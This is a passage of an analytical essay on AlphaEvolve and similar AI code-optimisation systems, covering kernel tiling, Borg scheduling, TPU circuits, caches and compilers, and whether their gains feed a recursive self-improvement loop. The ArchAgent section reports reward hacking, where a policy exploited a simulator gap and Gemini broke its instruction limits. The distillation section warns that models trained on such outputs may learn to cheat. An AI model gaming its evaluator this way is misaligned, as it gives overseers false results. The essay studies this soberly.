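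The reported speed-ups range from 1.25 to 17 times. The largest is for a small normalisation step on an MTIA chip, while an attention kernel for Llama, Meta's family of language models, became 4.6 times faster. (Attention is how a language model relates each piece of a text to the others.) These speed-ups are relative to PyTorch code, not to kernels that experts had tuned by hand, so they mainly measure how much room the standard software had for improvement. *KernelEvolve* also passed all 250 problems in KernelBench, but others have found loopholes in that benchmark, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

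A kernel's measured speedup also depends on what developers time. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University, reports on a kernel for mixture-of-experts models that runs 6.2 times as fast as the existing version when timed over the whole call from the program. It is 1.2 times as fast when only the work on the chip is timed. Most of the larger speedup comes from combining five separate launches into almost one, which benefits users but is different from making the arithmetic faster.

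Comparisons with the best human work show smaller speedups. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to optimize attention kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip, where engineers had already spent months on the leading kernels. AlphaEvolve uses its language model only to propose edits, but in AVO a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carries out the whole search step. The agent reads manuals, reviews its earlier versions, runs tests, studies where the kernel loses time, and saves a new version only if it gives correct answers and is at least as fast as the best so far. A second mechanism intervenes when the agent gets stuck.

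The agent ran for seven days without human help, tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, Nvidia's library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open kernel. In some settings the gain over cuDNN was only 0.4%, and in others it was too small to distinguish from measurement noise. Chen and colleagues used the same settings to guide the search and report the result, whereas Google DeepMind used a separate test set. However, when they asked the agent to adapt the kernel to a related form of attention, it took about 30 minutes, and the new kernel was faster than both cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 in every setting.

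AVO's largest single gain came from restructuring the code, not just adjusting numbers. The kernel had been checking whether it needed to rescale its intermediate results, and the check slowed it down. The agent removed the check, so the kernel always computes the rescaling factor and uses 1 when no rescaling is necessary. This made one type of attention 8.1% faster. Another change was more like choosing tile sizes. The agent moved some of the chip's storage slots from a group of threads that had slots to spare to two groups that had fewer, for a gain of 2.1%.

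Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with three evolutionary systems, including an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, and gave each the same amount of time. AVO's kernels were about 31% better than those of the best competing system. The main experiment covers only the forward pass of attention, in which a model computes its output. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, so the results don't directly show that AVO would make training cheaper.

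### Google's own successor for TPUs

Google's *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the newer system closest to AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write whole Pallas kernels for the TPU v6e. One agent plans an improvement, others write the code, fix errors and test it, and another tunes settings such as tile sizes. The tuning that AlphaEvolve did for Gemini's kernel in 2025 is now one routine step in a longer process, although MaxKernel tunes each kernel separately and doesn't produce a general rule. The system locks the tests before the work starts so that the agents can't change them to pass.

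Gemini needed feedback from the chip to solve most of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues asked it for 100 separate attempts at each of 50 tasks without feedback, it produced a working kernel for only 10 of them. With testing and repair, and five independent runs per task, it succeeded on all 50. On 34 tasks, the best kernel was faster than the code from Google's standard compiler. The average speed-up across all 50 was 1.62 times, with every slower kernel counted as a tie.

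Human experts had already written kernels for eight of the tasks, and on these MaxKernel seems about as good as the experts on average, but erratic. The experts' kernels were on average 2.43 times as fast as the compiler's, and MaxKernel's were 2.69 times as fast. (The paper's introduction gives 2.02 and 2.32, which don't match the results for the individual kernels.) MaxKernel's lead depends on a single kernel, for a variant called paged attention, where it reached 6.74 and the expert 2.41. Without that kernel, the experts would be slightly ahead, at 2.43 to 2.36. On another variant, the expert reached 4.65 and MaxKernel only 1.42.

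Two of the eight kernels are relevant to Gemini's. On plain matrix multiplication, the expert's and the agent's kernels were both only 3% faster than the compiler's, so there was almost nothing left to gain. On grouped matrix multiplication, the irregular type that mixture-of-experts models need, the expert's kernel was 1.69 times as fast as the compiler's and the agent's was 2.39 times as fast, so the agent's kernel was about 41% faster than the expert's. A 23% improvement over expert work is therefore plausible for a kernel that handles irregular shapes, but would be surprising for an ordinary one that experts had already tuned well. These results come from only one test of each type, on one kind of chip.

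MaxKernel has also sped up a complete training step, including the backward pass. For one layer design from Qwen3-Next, an open language model, the step ran 4.7 times as fast as it did with ordinary JAX code, though there was no expert kernel to compare it with. Wang and colleagues don't report any use of MaxKernel's kernels in training Gemini.

Some of this progress comes from better tools, not just better language models. Ye and colleagues tested this by using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in every run. In three runs it wrote code for an Nvidia chip directly, and in three others it used a special language whose compiler reports where a mistake is and what is slowing the program down. The task was a step in sorting data into clusters. The median result was 7% slower than an existing tuned kernel with direct coding and 14% faster with the special language, which also cut the agent's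 time by about half. The test included only six runs on one task, and the best direct run beat the weakest run in the special language.

When a type of failure recurs, the agents in CAKE also help improve these tools by turning it into a new compiler check or adding a missing feature to the language. People decide whether to merge the change. This is closer to direct self-modification than AlphaEvolve's tiling rule is, because the agents change the software they work with, although the language model's weights stay the same.

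## Data-centre scheduling, chip circuits and attention code

The tiling rule is the only AlphaEvolve result for which Google has published an effect on Gemini's training time. AlphaEvolve has also worked on job scheduling in Google's data centres, a TPU circuit, attention code and, by 2026, several other parts of the company's computing. Most of these have little or no known connection to training.

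### How Google assigns jobs to machines

Borg is the system that assigns jobs to Google's machines. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that it runs hundreds of thousands of jobs from many thousands of applications, in clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines.

Each job needs processors (CPUs) and memory. If a machine runs out of CPUs while it still has plenty of memory, no more jobs fit and the leftover memory goes to waste. Engineers call this unused capacity stranded.

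Placing jobs so that little capacity is stranded is a version of bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible. Each Borg job has two sizes, CPU and memory, and both have to fit. Bin packing is hard even with a complete list of the items, and Borg has to place each job as it arrives, without knowing what will come next. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* points out that a closely related task is also hard because nobody knows at the start how long a job will last.

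Borg therefore uses a heuristic. It scores each machine that has room for the job and picks the one with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives. AlphaEvolve rewrote the scoring function, starting from the one Google already used.

The new function begins with two ratios. One is `cpu_residual`, which is `required.cpu / free.cpu`, and the other is `mem_residual`, which is `required.mem / free.mem`. (The names are confusing, because each ratio measures the share of the free capacity that the job would take, not the share that would remain.) The function then combines them:

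```
return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
               mem_residual / cpu_residual +
               cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, the ratios of needed to free CPU and memory are both 0.5, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On a machine with 4 CPUs and 64 GB free, the CPU ratio is still 0.5 but the memory ratio is 0.125, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875. The job goes to the machine with 16 GB free because its score is higher.

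This choice is sensible because two such jobs fill the 16 GB machine exactly, whereas on the 64 GB machine they would use all four CPUs and leave 48 GB unusable. It also keeps the larger machine free for jobs that need more memory. For example, a job needing 2 CPUs and 32 GB would score −3 on the larger machine and wouldn't fit on the smaller one.

The last two terms account for most of this effect. They add up to 2 when the ratios are equal and grow without limit as the ratios move apart, so a badly matched machine gets a very low score. The first two terms lower the score of machines that the job would nearly fill, but they never add up to more than 2 because Borg only scores machines with enough room. The same job scores −2.5 on a machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GB free, but −4 on one with exactly 2 CPUs and 8 GB free, even though the second placement would leave no CPU or memory stranded.

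So the rule also tends to spread jobs out. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg (2015)*, an online summary of the paper by Verma and colleagues, explains the trade-off. Spreading jobs out leaves room for sudden increases in their demands, while packing them tightly keeps some machines completely empty. Google Research notes that operators need empty machines for system updates and very large jobs. Used alone, the evolved rule would tend to leave fewer machines empty, which may be one reason Borg doesn't use it that way.

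### What the scheduling rule saves

During the search, a simulator of Google's data centres scored each candidate rule on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. Google DeepMind then tested the best rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It did better than the existing rule, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

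At worst, a bad version of the rule would have wasted capacity, because the rule only ranks machines that can run the job.

Recovering 0.7% of the capacity of a 10,000-machine cluster is equivalent to adding 70 machines. But the 0.7% covers all of Google's computing, including work other than AI training. Google hasn't published how much of the recovered capacity goes to Gemini.

The rule probably also has little direct effect on the placement of large training runs. It is based only on CPUs and memory, whereas *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes a different procedure for the TPU v4. The chips come in cubes of 64, spread over 16 machines, and 64 cubes make up a supercomputer. A researcher asks for a block of chips in a particular shape, say 8 by 8 by 8. Borg then chooses eight free cubes, and optical switches connect them. A job that takes whole cubes leaves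 no odd amounts of memory for other jobs to fill, so the balance between free CPUs and free memory probably matters little.

The rule could still help with the ordinary computing that supports a training run, such as preparing text. AlphaEvolve's own searches may also benefit when their evaluators run on ordinary processors. Google has not measured either effect.

Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and error to place the jobs. It chose AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and because engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do. The white paper gives no figures for the difference in performance. Being able to understand the rule is a large advantage in a system that nearly everything else depends on. Anyone can work out by hand why the job above goes to the smaller machine, whereas a neural network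 would give a score without a reason.

The formula also has no finely adjusted constants, so this gain doesn't seem to come from tuning numbers. It's unclear how original the rule is, because Google hasn't published the one it replaced.

### The circuit in the TPU

Hardware engineers describe a circuit in Verilog before anyone decides where its parts go on the chip. Programs called synthesis tools then translate the description into logic gates, simplifying it where they can. Engineers spend months rewriting the Verilog by hand to make a circuit smaller or make it use less power.

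Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it computes. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple edit that removed unnecessary bits.

A circuit can have bits it doesn't need. In a made-up example, a circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers, each at most 255, and stores the product in 20 bits. The largest possible product is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits, so the top four bits are always zero. Those four bits still take up space and may use power, but they can be removed without changing any result.

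Google required verification that the edited circuit still worked correctly, and TPU designers validated the change. Google then included the circuit in an upcoming TPU. The white paper calls this Gemini's first direct contribution to the arithmetic circuits of a TPU. Google had already used an older system, AlphaChip, at a different stage of design. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes its use in arranging the blocks of three TPU generations.

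However, the white paper also says that the improvement was "independently caught by downstream synthesis tools", so the finished chip might have been the same, or nearly the same, without AlphaEvolve. The net saving in area and power could well be zero, and Google gives no figure for either. Google fairly presents the result as a demonstration that AlphaEvolve can improve the source code early in the design process.

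Google made stronger claims a year later, in May 2026. Google DeepMind reported that it regularly used AlphaEvolve in TPU design, and Jeff Dean credited the system with a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs.

It isn't clear whether Dean meant the circuit from 2025 or a later one that Google hasn't described. "Counterintuitive" would be a strange word for the 2025 edit, which the white paper calls simple and which standard tools also found. There is no published measurement of what AlphaEvolve has contributed to a TPU.

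The chip that carries the circuit is also unknown. In 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (running a finished model). Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, says that Google designed them in partnership with Google DeepMind, but doesn't mention AlphaEvolve. A TPU 8t pod (a large group of connected chips) has nearly three times the computing power of its predecessor. Vahdat credits this to a balance of faster arithmetic, shared memory and faster connections between chips. Nobody outside Google can say how much, if anything, AlphaEvolve contributed to the gain.

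Chip design could be an important way to make training cheaper, because Gemini trains on TPUs and a better chip speeds up far more than one kernel. But designing a chip often takes years, whereas AlphaEvolve can find a new tiling rule in days, according to the white paper. A smaller circuit saves electricity or leaves designers room for something more useful, but it doesn't speed up training by itself.

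### The attention code

For a text of 8,000 tokens, a straightforward attention program computes a table of 64 million comparisons and moves it in and out of the chip's main memory. FlashAttention avoids moving the full table by computing it in blocks that fit in fast memory, much as tiling does for matrix multiplication.

Google's engineers write FlashAttention as a Pallas kernel, with JAX code around it to prepare the inputs and process the outputs. The XLA compiler translates all this into instructions for the chip in several stages, adding detail at each one. Engineers use the intermediate versions mainly to find faults and don't normally edit them.

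Google DeepMind had AlphaEvolve edit this intermediate code directly. The kernel became 32% faster, and the steps before and after it became 15% faster. Google doesn't report the combined speed-up, which must lie between those figures, or how much faster the whole model became.

The work on attention code was for inference, not training. According to the white paper, the code came from a "highly impactful transformer model used for inference at scale on GPUs". This is easy to miss in Google DeepMind's announcement, which reports "up to a 32.5% speedup" under a heading about both training and inference.

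Training involves some inference, for example when a model produces answers and learns from people's ratings of them, and AlphaEvolve uses Gemini for inference. But Google doesn't name the model whose code AlphaEvolve improved, and it trains and runs Gemini on its own TPUs. Google also doesn't say that it put the faster code into use, and refers only to "future savings in compute and energy" in its announcement.

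This task needed much more checking than the scheduling rule or the tiling rule, since an edit to compiled code can easily change the answers. AlphaEvolve's evaluator compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. People have to do more work before approving a result when AlphaEvolve is allowed to change a broader range of code.

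### Processor caches

The better caching rule in Google DeepMind's May 2026 report applies to a processor's quick-access memory, or cache. When the cache is full, a replacement policy determines what the processor discards to make room. A common policy discards whatever has gone unused the longest.

In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write such policies for a simulated processor. On recordings of Google workloads that the company has made public, the best earlier policy let the processor complete 2.9% more instructions per clock cycle than the commonly used one. After two days, AlphaEvolve had a policy that reached 8.2%, and the paper reports the difference as a gain of 5.3%. On a set of test programs that researchers have studied for years, an 18-day search gained only 0.9% over the best earlier policy.

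These are simulations of general-purpose processors, not of TPUs, and Gupta and colleagues don't report that Google has built the policies into a chip. They tested the new policy for Google's workloads on longer stretches of the same 11 workloads that had guided the search, so the 5.3% may not carry over to other workloads.

The search also produced an example of reward hacking. An early policy seemed to beat the best existing one by 3% to 4%, but it relied on an operation that the simulator doesn't support. The simulator had a check against this operation, but compiling the program to run fast removed the check. The researchers caught the problem. They also had to verify by hand that later policies would work in real hardware, because Gemini's policies sometimes broke the limits in its instructions.

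In the 18-day search, AlphaEvolve added new logic to an existing policy, such as a small counter that makes frequently used data harder to discard. The researchers then let it adjust 13 numbers in the finished policy separately for each test program. This tuning gained another 1.5%, more than the new logic had, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because each tuned version had to suit only one program. A follow-up, *ArchAgent v2* (2026), applies the system to prefetching, in which a processor loads data before a program requests it.

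### Spanner and compilers

Spanner is a large Google database. It saves new data in sorted files and merges them from time to time, so it writes the same data to storage more than once. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging and reduced write amplification, the amount written for each unit of data stored, by 20%. If storing one gigabyte used to mean writing ten, it would now mean writing eight. Google DeepMind's report gives no other details about this result and doesn't link it to AI training.

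Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had provided insights for compilers that made software nearly 9% smaller. This almost certainly refers to Magellan (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), a system that uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite the heuristics inside a compiler. One of these heuristics controls inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code.

Magellan's inlining rule made more than ten of Google's programs 8.79% smaller on average than the standard rule in LLVM, a widely used open compiler. But Google was already using a neural network for these decisions, which had made the programs 8.52% smaller, so the new rule improved on it by only about 0.3%. The more useful gain may be that the rule is 143 lines of readable code, which engineers can maintain without a neural network inside the compiler.

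Chen and colleagues also tried to use inlining to make programs faster, and their results are relevant to whether better Gemini models make AlphaEvolve more effective. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, the search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at a result 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule, while the search with Gemini 3 Pro stalled at about the speed of LLVM's rule. The search did better than LLVM's rule, by 0.61%, only when Gemini 3 Pro started from the best program that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found.

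This comparison replaces one generation of Gemini with the next on a task from Google's own infrastructure, so it is more relevant than the one in AlphaEvolve's white paper, which compared a small model with a mixture of models on a mathematical problem. It suggests that a newer model helps, and that it helps more when it can build on an older model's work. The evidence is still thin, because only one search of each kind is reported, the searches ran for different numbers of steps, and speed measurements are noisy.

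Magellan also uses an ordinary tuning program to set most of the numbers, while Gemini works mainly on the logic. In the experiments on program size, this cut the share of candidates that failed from over 65% to 13%. The same kind of tuning did very well in the study of 121 evolutionary searches.

The part of Magellan closest to training concerns sharding, or dividing a model's calculations among many TPUs. A good division limits the time the chips spend exchanging data and fits within their memory. Chen and colleagues used problems from a public contest, some based on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The rule Magellan found after a week of searching did about as well as the contest's top entries on problems not used in the search. When the paper appeared in January 2026, the contest's organisers had not finished connecting the work to XLA. Using such a rule for Gemini could speed up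 training directly, but there is no public sign that Google has done so.

### Which results reach Gemini's training

| Route | What changed | Measured gain | Who approved it | Link to Gemini's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | Borg's rule for scoring machines | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | Google, after simulation and a test on unseen workloads | Indirect, size unknown |
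| TPU circuit | Verilog code with unnecessary bits | None published | TPU designers | Possible, if Gemini trains on the chip that contains it |
| Attention code | Compiled code for one model on GPUs | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster | Human experts confirmed it was correct; no announced use | None known; the model's code serves inference |
| Processor caches | Rule for discarding data | 5.3% more instructions per cycle, in simulation | Researchers checked it by hand; no announced use | None known |
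| Spanner | Rules for merging files | 20% less write amplification | Not published | None known |
| Compiler, inlining | Rule for copying functions into programs | Programs 8.79% smaller than with LLVM's rule | Not published | None known |
| Compiler, sharding | Rule for dividing a model among TPUs | About equal to the top contest entries | No announced use | Possible, if Google adopts it |

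## How the savings reach the next model, and how large the effect is

AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training about 1% shorter, but a shorter training run doesn't by itself improve AlphaEvolve. For that, the saving has to lead to a better Gemini and AlphaEvolve has to run on that model, with people at Google making decisions at every step.

### From a faster kernel to a better search

| Step | Delay | What people decide |
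|---|---|---|
| Gemini proposes a better tiling rule | Days of automated search | Which kernel to work on and how to score candidates |
| Engineers put the rule into use | Not published | Whether the rule is good enough |
| Training gets cheaper | None, once a run uses the rule | Which training runs use it |
| Google spends or pockets the saving | Not published | Whether to buy more training with it |
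| Google trains a later Gemini | Weeks or months | The model's data, size and design |
| AlphaEvolve moves to the new Gemini | Perhaps a month or two | Whether and when to switch |
| AlphaEvolve's searches get better | Days or weeks per search | Which programs to work on next |

Google DeepMind describes the gains so far as "moderate" and says the feedback loops for improving the next AlphaEvolve are "on the order of months". The search for the tiling rule took only days, so most of the delay must come from the other steps.

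Moving AlphaEvolve to a newer Gemini seems quick but not automatic. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and by January 2026 Magellan had reported results with it. But the AlphaEvolve described in the May 2025 white paper still ran on Gemini 2.0, although a trial version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out since March. Switching to a newer model also doesn't improve old results by itself. Someone has to pick another program and start another search.

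The loop can most easily break when Google decides what to do with the saving. Suppose a training run would have taken 100 days and now takes 99. If Google sticks to its training plan, it gets essentially the same Gemini model a day earlier, and AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, searches no better than it would have. If Google keeps the chips running for the full 100 days, it can train on about 1% more text, and the model should come out very slightly better. Google could also use the chips to answer customers' questions on the spare day, or spend less on electricity.

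Google hasn't said which it did. A company short of chips will probably use any that become free, but not necessarily to train Gemini.

The saving also depends on which training runs use the new rule, because laboratories train many experimental models for every one they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. If Google's split is similar, the new rule saves 0.1% of the research computing if it speeds up only the final runs, but the full 1% if it speeds up the experiments equally. Google DeepMind says the rule helps the Gemini team's "research and engineering velocity", so the experiments probably benefit at least somewhat.

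The automatic search also saves time for kernel engineers, which Google DeepMind wants them to spend on more strategic problems. That could help the next Gemini even if Google used the saved chip time only to cut costs, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would help.

### How much a saving of 1% is worth

If Google reinvests everything, 1% less training time has the same effect as having 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as many chips. A useful comparison is with algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. If that requirement falls to a third each year, a 1% saving is equivalent to

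365 × ln(1.01) / ln(3) ≈ 3.3 days

of ordinary progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of the yearly rate. Some cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, and others cover the whole process.

| What the estimate covers | Fall in required computing power per year | What a 1% saving is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 9 days |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 4 days |
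| Pretraining, general estimate | 3 times | 3.3 days |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 2.9 days |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10 times | 1.6 days |

For a model like Gemini, the saving is therefore worth between about a day and a half and four days. Because the reported 1% is rounded, the saving at the 3-times rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 days. Even if the 0.7% of capacity that the scheduling rule recovers helped Gemini's training as much as 0.7% more chips would, the two savings together would be worth less than six days at that rate.

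The gain in the model's ability is correspondingly small. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, based on Epoch's data, implies that 1% more computing power raises the index by about 0.065 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the gain from the tiling rule is about a fifteenth of the difference between those two versions.

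However, progress in training often consists of many small gains. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4.4% each. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, though it calls this figure very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

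So a 1% gain is a normal contribution to progress, and AlphaEvolve's overall effect depends on how many such gains it can find. To match threefold algorithmic progress per year, it would have to find about 110 every year, and Google has announced one.

### How gains can build on one another

Suppose one generation of Gemini finds an improvement of size *g*, and each later generation finds one that is *k* times as large as the one before. The number *k* is the loop gain. If it is below 1, the improvements shrink, and all of them together add up to

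*g* + *gk* + *gk*² + … = *g*/(1 − *k*).

If the first improvement is 1% and the loop gain is 0.5, the later improvements are 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total approaches 2%. With a loop gain of 0.9, the total approaches 10%. With a loop gain of 1, every later improvement is also 1%.

If the loop gain is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last. With a loop gain of 1.2 and a first improvement of 1%, the tenth improvement is 5.2%, and the first ten add up to about 26%. Progress is still slow at first, and no single improvement reaches 10% until the fourteenth. A loop that starts at 1% and takes months per cycle needs a loop gain well above 1 to become fast within a few years.

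For the sum to measure feedback, *k* should count only what the earlier improvement caused. If a later Gemini finds another 1% saving because Google trained it with several times as much computing power, the tiling rule caused almost none of that saving.

Counted this way, the loop gain of the tiling rule alone is probably close to zero. The rule can improve the next Gemini by about 0.065 points on Epoch's index. For *k* to be 0.5, that improvement would have to let Gemini find a further 0.5% saving that it would otherwise have missed. In Magellan's few experiments, even a new generation of Gemini improved the point at which a search stalled by only about 2.4%, which suggests that 0.065 points would help very little.

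This argument is weaker for AlphaEvolve as a whole, since a better Gemini helps with every search that Google runs. If Google ran thousands of searches on its training code, many tiny improvements could add up to a noticeable one. Google DeepMind expects something similar. It thinks the results so far will persuade more people to write good evaluators for their problems, leading to more discoveries, and that AlphaEvolve will improve along with language models, "especially as they become even better at coding". But the published ablations don't measure how much a slightly better Gemini would improve a search, so nobody outside Google can quantify the wider loop.

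### The limit on faster code

The loop gain also can't stay the same forever, because a chip can do only so many calculations per second, and tuning the code can at best use all of that capacity. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast.

If this were true of Gemini's entire training run, a perfect version of AlphaEvolve that removed all the wasted time from every kernel would double the effective compute. At the 3-times rate, this equals about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress, and Google could get this gain only once. If the loop gain had been above 1 along the way, it would have had to fall as the waste ran out. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A growth spurt can also end because the parts of training that AI can't improve come to make up most of the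 cost.

New learning algorithms have much more room to speed up training, because they reduce the number of calculations that a model needs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700. Nobody knows where the limit to such progress is, if there is one. New chips raise the number of calculations per second, but they take a long time to design and need factories and electricity.

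AI probably helps most where the total possible gain is small, which limits the loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give a bigger boost where results are easier to check. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can get a clear result by timing a tiling rule on a real chip. Testing whether a new learning algorithm is better usually requires training models with it, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

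AlphaEvolve can also improve more than kernels. Google DeepMind reports that after AlphaEvolve's search, Klarna's model trained twice as fast and also became better, which a change of tiling alone would not achieve. In the same report, Google DeepMind mentions advances in "neural network building blocks", without figures. If Google applies such results to Gemini, the savings could exceed what faster code alone allows. There is no public sign yet that such results have produced a saving in Gemini's training.

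### Training Gemini on AlphaEvolve's results

Besides saving computing power, AlphaEvolve could improve later versions of Gemini through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger system so that it learns to produce similar output directly. AlphaEvolve is stronger than Gemini alone on problems with a good evaluator, because it can make thousands of attempts and build on the ones that work.

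For example, the program that found the 48-multiplication algorithm needed 15 successive changes. Google could train a later Gemini on those changes and similar ones. The new model might then make several of the changes in its first attempt, giving later searches a head start. Google DeepMind says "a natural next step" is to consider this kind of training, called distillation, and that it would likely improve the next version of AlphaEvolve. It hasn't announced any such training.

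Unlike a faster kernel, which only reduces the compute needed for training, distillation changes what the next Gemini learns, so neither the ceiling on chip efficiency nor the 1% figure applies to it. Its benefit could be much larger or close to nothing.

AlphaEvolve produces examples only for problems that a computer can score, so a model trained on them might become better at optimising code without becoming better at much else. Reward hacking is also more dangerous when the examples are used for training. Engineers can throw away a kernel that gets a high score by cheating, but a model that has trained on many such kernels may have learned to cheat. Google would need to filter the examples carefully, and couldn't rely only on the evaluator that gave the false scores.

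### Whether such loops can sustain themselves

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code behind later AI. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, it helps to build more of them. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini is part of the software loop, and its TPU circuit is a very small part of the chip-technology loop. AlphaEvolve also has a small part in the chip-production loop. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a semiconductor manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its computational lithography software run several times as fast. This software simulates the printing of circuits onto chips.

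The software loop can run fastest because improving code doesn't require building new factories. Researchers therefore disagree most about whether this loop alone could speed up progress if the number of chips stayed fixed.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that automating AI research could make software progress accelerate. They assume that AI does all of the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But research also gets harder, because the easy ideas are found first. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and each later one needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The second doubling then takes nine months with twice the workforce, and the third takes less than seven with four times the workforce. If each doubling needs three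 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Eth and Davidson conclude from past data on software that the growth in the AI workforce could outweigh the growing difficulty.

The main objection is that researchers need computing power for experiments. A laboratory with enough chips for 20 large experiments a week can still run only 20 when it has ten times as many AI researchers. They might choose better experiments or stop bad ones earlier, but they will eventually have to wait for chips. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both helped write, calls the result inconclusive.

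The tiling rule helps with this bottleneck, since a faster kernel means that experiments need less chip time too. But a laboratory that could run 1% more experiments would still have to wait for chips.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute the disagreement to a lack of strong evidence, because earlier work used flawed data and models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. This would be expensive, and a much cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

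Cunningham and colleagues also work out how strong the feedback is now. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it in too many ways, and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration. This means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. In their model it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

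- the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
- the increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index
- the number of points that a given proportional improvement in algorithms adds

They set the first number at 1 and the third at 6.5. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, so each point on the index has to add about 15% to research effort. They test this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when its effect on productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the required 15%.

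The product is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, and it plays the same role as the loop gain above. If Google's AI research as a whole had this much feedback, and Google reinvested the entire saving, the 1% from the tiling rule would eventually grow to about 2.5%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those figures give a product of about 0.14 to 0.28, so the 1% would grow to at most about 1.4%.

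But this calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. The return to research is 1 only if algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and nothing else changes, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, which is below the 9%. But research effort may also be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

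Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is reasonable because, although the evidence so far leans against a self-sustaining loop, the benefit from each new model has probably been rising, and an average over the past year and a half could hide a recent jump. In forecasts METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%.

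Even a self-sustaining loop could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its other abilities improve much more slowly. AlphaEvolve would fit that description well because it works only on problems that an automatic test can score.

Revenue also creates a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which help to train better AI. Google now sells AlphaEvolve to other companies, so AlphaEvolve contributes to this loop too, and could do so even if it were never used on Gemini's training code again.

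### What other laboratories report

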